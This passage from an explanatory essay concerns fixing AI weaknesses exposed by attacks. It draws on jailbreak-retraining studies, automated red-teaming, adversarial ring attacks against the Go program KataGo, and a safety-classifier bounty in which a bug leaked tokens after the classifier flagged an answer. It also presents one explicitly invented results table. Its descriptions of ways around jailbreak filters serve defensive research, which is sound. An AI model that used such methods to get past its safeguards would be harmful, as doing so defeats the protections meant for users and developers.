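The number of variants mattered a great deal. Retraining on the original examples alone left an average attack success rate of 12% across both kinds of variant, while retraining on the full set lowered it to about 1.3%. Another defence had a model write text patterns to block. This defence worked well on familiar variants but lost much more of its effect on unfamiliar ones, as expected of a filter tied to wording.

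Peng and colleagues didn't test whether the summaries helped. The model that wrote the variants also saw the original attack, so it could copy something important that its summary missed. Their check for false refusals was also fairly easy to pass. The harmless prompts in training and testing came from the same collection of ordinary chats, which probably contains few prompts that look like jailbreaks.

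Developers have since started looking for example attacks themselves instead of waiting for attackers to supply them. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company uses a trained attacker to find weaknesses in a browser agent and patches them before anyone exploits them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute Google's claim that repairs take long-term effort, pointing to methods that block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. A fast repair helps only if the developer notices the attack, though, and Peng and colleagues warn that it may not be enough when a single harmful answer could do great damage.

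### The Go programs

Go provides the clearest case of people understanding an attack and still failing to repair the weakness. KataGo, a free Go program, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo. The opponent had unlimited queries to KataGo's network but no access to its weights.

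The first successful attack tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo wasn't searching ahead. The researchers understood the problem and wrote a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result. The attacker then lost all 1,000 test games, and KataGo played about as well as before.

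They then trained a new attacker against the repaired program, and it found a different attack. In Go, players capture stones by surrounding them. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attacker builds a small group, lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo could save the ring, but it typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before it loses the stones, often just one move before. This attacker won 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, although it otherwise plays so badly that amateurs can beat it.

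A human expert can understand this strategy well enough to use it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. He also beat Leela Zero, another program, against which the original attacker had won only 6% of its games. Understanding the idea let him adapt it to a new target, whereas the original attacker mostly repeated what had worked against KataGo.

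KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of training games from positions with such rings. The repair seemed to work very well at first, but it proved less effective after someone retrained the attacker. In this table, "visits" measure how far KataGo searches before each move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than any human.

| KataGo version | Attacker | Visits | Attacker's wins |
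|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the repair | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Original | 32 | 0 of 50 games |
| May 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Retrained again | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | Retrained again | 65,536 | 56% |

The December figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, and the May 2024 figure comes from the full study, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024). The researchers also ran nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns training. The final defender could beat the earlier attackers, but the last attacker won 42% of games against it even at 65,536 visits. Another new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the training gave partial protection.

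Nearly all the reliable new attacks still used a ring. They differed in the size of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it, which hardly matter to a human player. In the forum discussion of *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer likewise described two apparently new attacks as the old one again. A person would put them all in one category, but the program's training on some of them didn't carry over to the rest.

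People knew what the attacker did, but they didn't know why KataGo failed. Its developer had suggested that its type of neural network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods, might have learned a way of judging groups that fails for large ones. Tseng and colleagues tested this sensible guess by training a Go program with a different kind of network, a vision transformer. The program reached roughly the level of top human players, but a retrained ring attack beat it in 78% of games. They now suspect that the weakness comes from training these programs only through games against themselves. A developer who had trusted the first explanation would have rebuilt the program without removing the weakness.

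### How far the comparison goes

A description is more useful for defending a language model than a Go program. Someone has to turn the idea of rings into training positions for KataGo, whereas a language model can use a written description directly. GPT-5, for example, caught more jailbreaks when its prompt included a taxonomy. KataGo also had no other defenses, and its weights stayed fixed while the attacker trained. A company running a language model can add filters, suspend accounts and change the model during an attack. An open-weight language model is much closer to KataGo's position, because anyone can download it and attack it in private.

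Other differences should make Go programs easier to defend than language models. A player has a limited number of legal moves, nobody disputes who won, and a program doesn't have to become worse at ordinary games to resist attacks. Safeguards for language models must handle almost any text, depend on fallible judges, and annoy real users when they are too strict. Tseng and colleagues therefore take their results as a warning for other fields.

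The Go experiments also suggest training a new attacker against the repaired model, a test missing from the published results for GPT-Red. OpenAI trained GPT-Red against models up to GPT-5.5 and then used it to attack GPT-5.6. GPT-Red could adjust each attack as it went along, but its training had ended. KataGo's repairs also looked strong against existing attackers but failed when researchers trained new ones against the finished program. OpenAI plans to train stronger versions of GPT-Red, and their success rate against GPT-5.6 would better measure how well that model's repairs hold.

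### When a description misdirects the repair

In the limerick example, an engineer who believes the summary "storytelling" builds a filter that catches requests for verse inside stories. The logged attacks all stop working, and the team closes the finding. Plain requests still succeed if they avoid the word "limerick", because the target was reacting to that word.

Meanwhile, the filter refuses requests for a rhyming bedtime story or a poem for a character in a school play. Suppose the model receives a million messages a day, 2% of them ask for a story with some verse in it, and the filter refuses 38% of those. Then it refuses 7,600 harmless requests a day because they involve verse, which never caused the problem.

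This could have happened in the bounty programme for Constitutional Classifiers, where one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues investigated and found that the classifier had worked correctly, but a bug let users receive up to 128 more tokens after it had flagged an answer. If someone had described the prompt's wording as the cause and retrained the classifier on it, the bug would have remained, and the classifier might have become stricter for no benefit.

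Many of the best-scoring reports came from getting the target to write very long answers, another cause that was easy to miss. The grader gave these answers points because they covered so much ground, even when much of the content was harmless. A team that treated every high score as a successful jailbreak could end up training a filter to block long technical answers.

Training a classifier directly on attacks avoids errors in a written description, but the classifier can still learn the wrong feature. If every limerick attack in the training data contains a story, it can learn to flag stories. That error may be harder to notice because the team has no description to check. Adding harmless examples matched to the attacks reduces the risk whether or not the team uses a description.

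### Testing a repair on held-out variants

A good test includes attacks that the repair should stop only if the team has understood the weakness. Peng and colleagues provide a useful starting point with their familiar variants, unfamiliar variants and harmless prompts. For the limerick rule, the team could compare the story filter with a classifier trained to recognise the form of a limerick whatever the user calls it. Invented results might look like this:

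| Test set | No repair | Story filter | Verse-form classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged attacks that succeed | 60% | 2% | 3% |
| New stories, such as a wedding toast, that succeed | 58% | 5% | 4% |
| Plain requests that avoid the word "limerick" and succeed | 57% | 56% | 6% |
| Harmless requests for verse in stories, refused | 1% | 38% | 1% |
| Harmless requests for other short poems, refused | 1% | 1% | 4% |

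On the first two rows, the story filter looks as good as the better repair. Its weakness shows on the plain requests, which keep the real cause but drop the story. The harmless rows show each repair's drawbacks, and the last one shows a problem in the verse-form classifier that the team can work on.

The plain requests are also the ones a team is most likely to forget. If the person or model writing the variants starts from the summary "storytelling", every variant will contain a story, and the test will contain the same mistake it is supposed to catch. At least one writer should work from the logged attacks without seeing the summary, list possible causes, and write variants for each. Evidence from inside the model can suggest causes, since LOCA's patches point to particular places in a prompt. The writers should not show their variants to whoever makes the repair. Once an engineer has adjusted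 a filter to pass the test, the team needs new variants.

A clean result is weaker evidence when fewer variants are tested. If none of $n$ independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 100 attempts, that is 3%, which is enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

Finally, the team should run a new automated search against the repaired system, ideally with an attacker that trains against it, and compare the effort needed to find an attack before and after the repair. Cunningham and colleagues report discoveries per thousand attempts and hours per discovery, which allow this comparison. A person should then read whatever the search finds. If the new attack is a variant of the old strategy, like the larger rings in the KataGo case, the repair was too narrow. If it is a different strategy, like the attack in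 which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason, the repair may have worked, and the new attack needs its own description.
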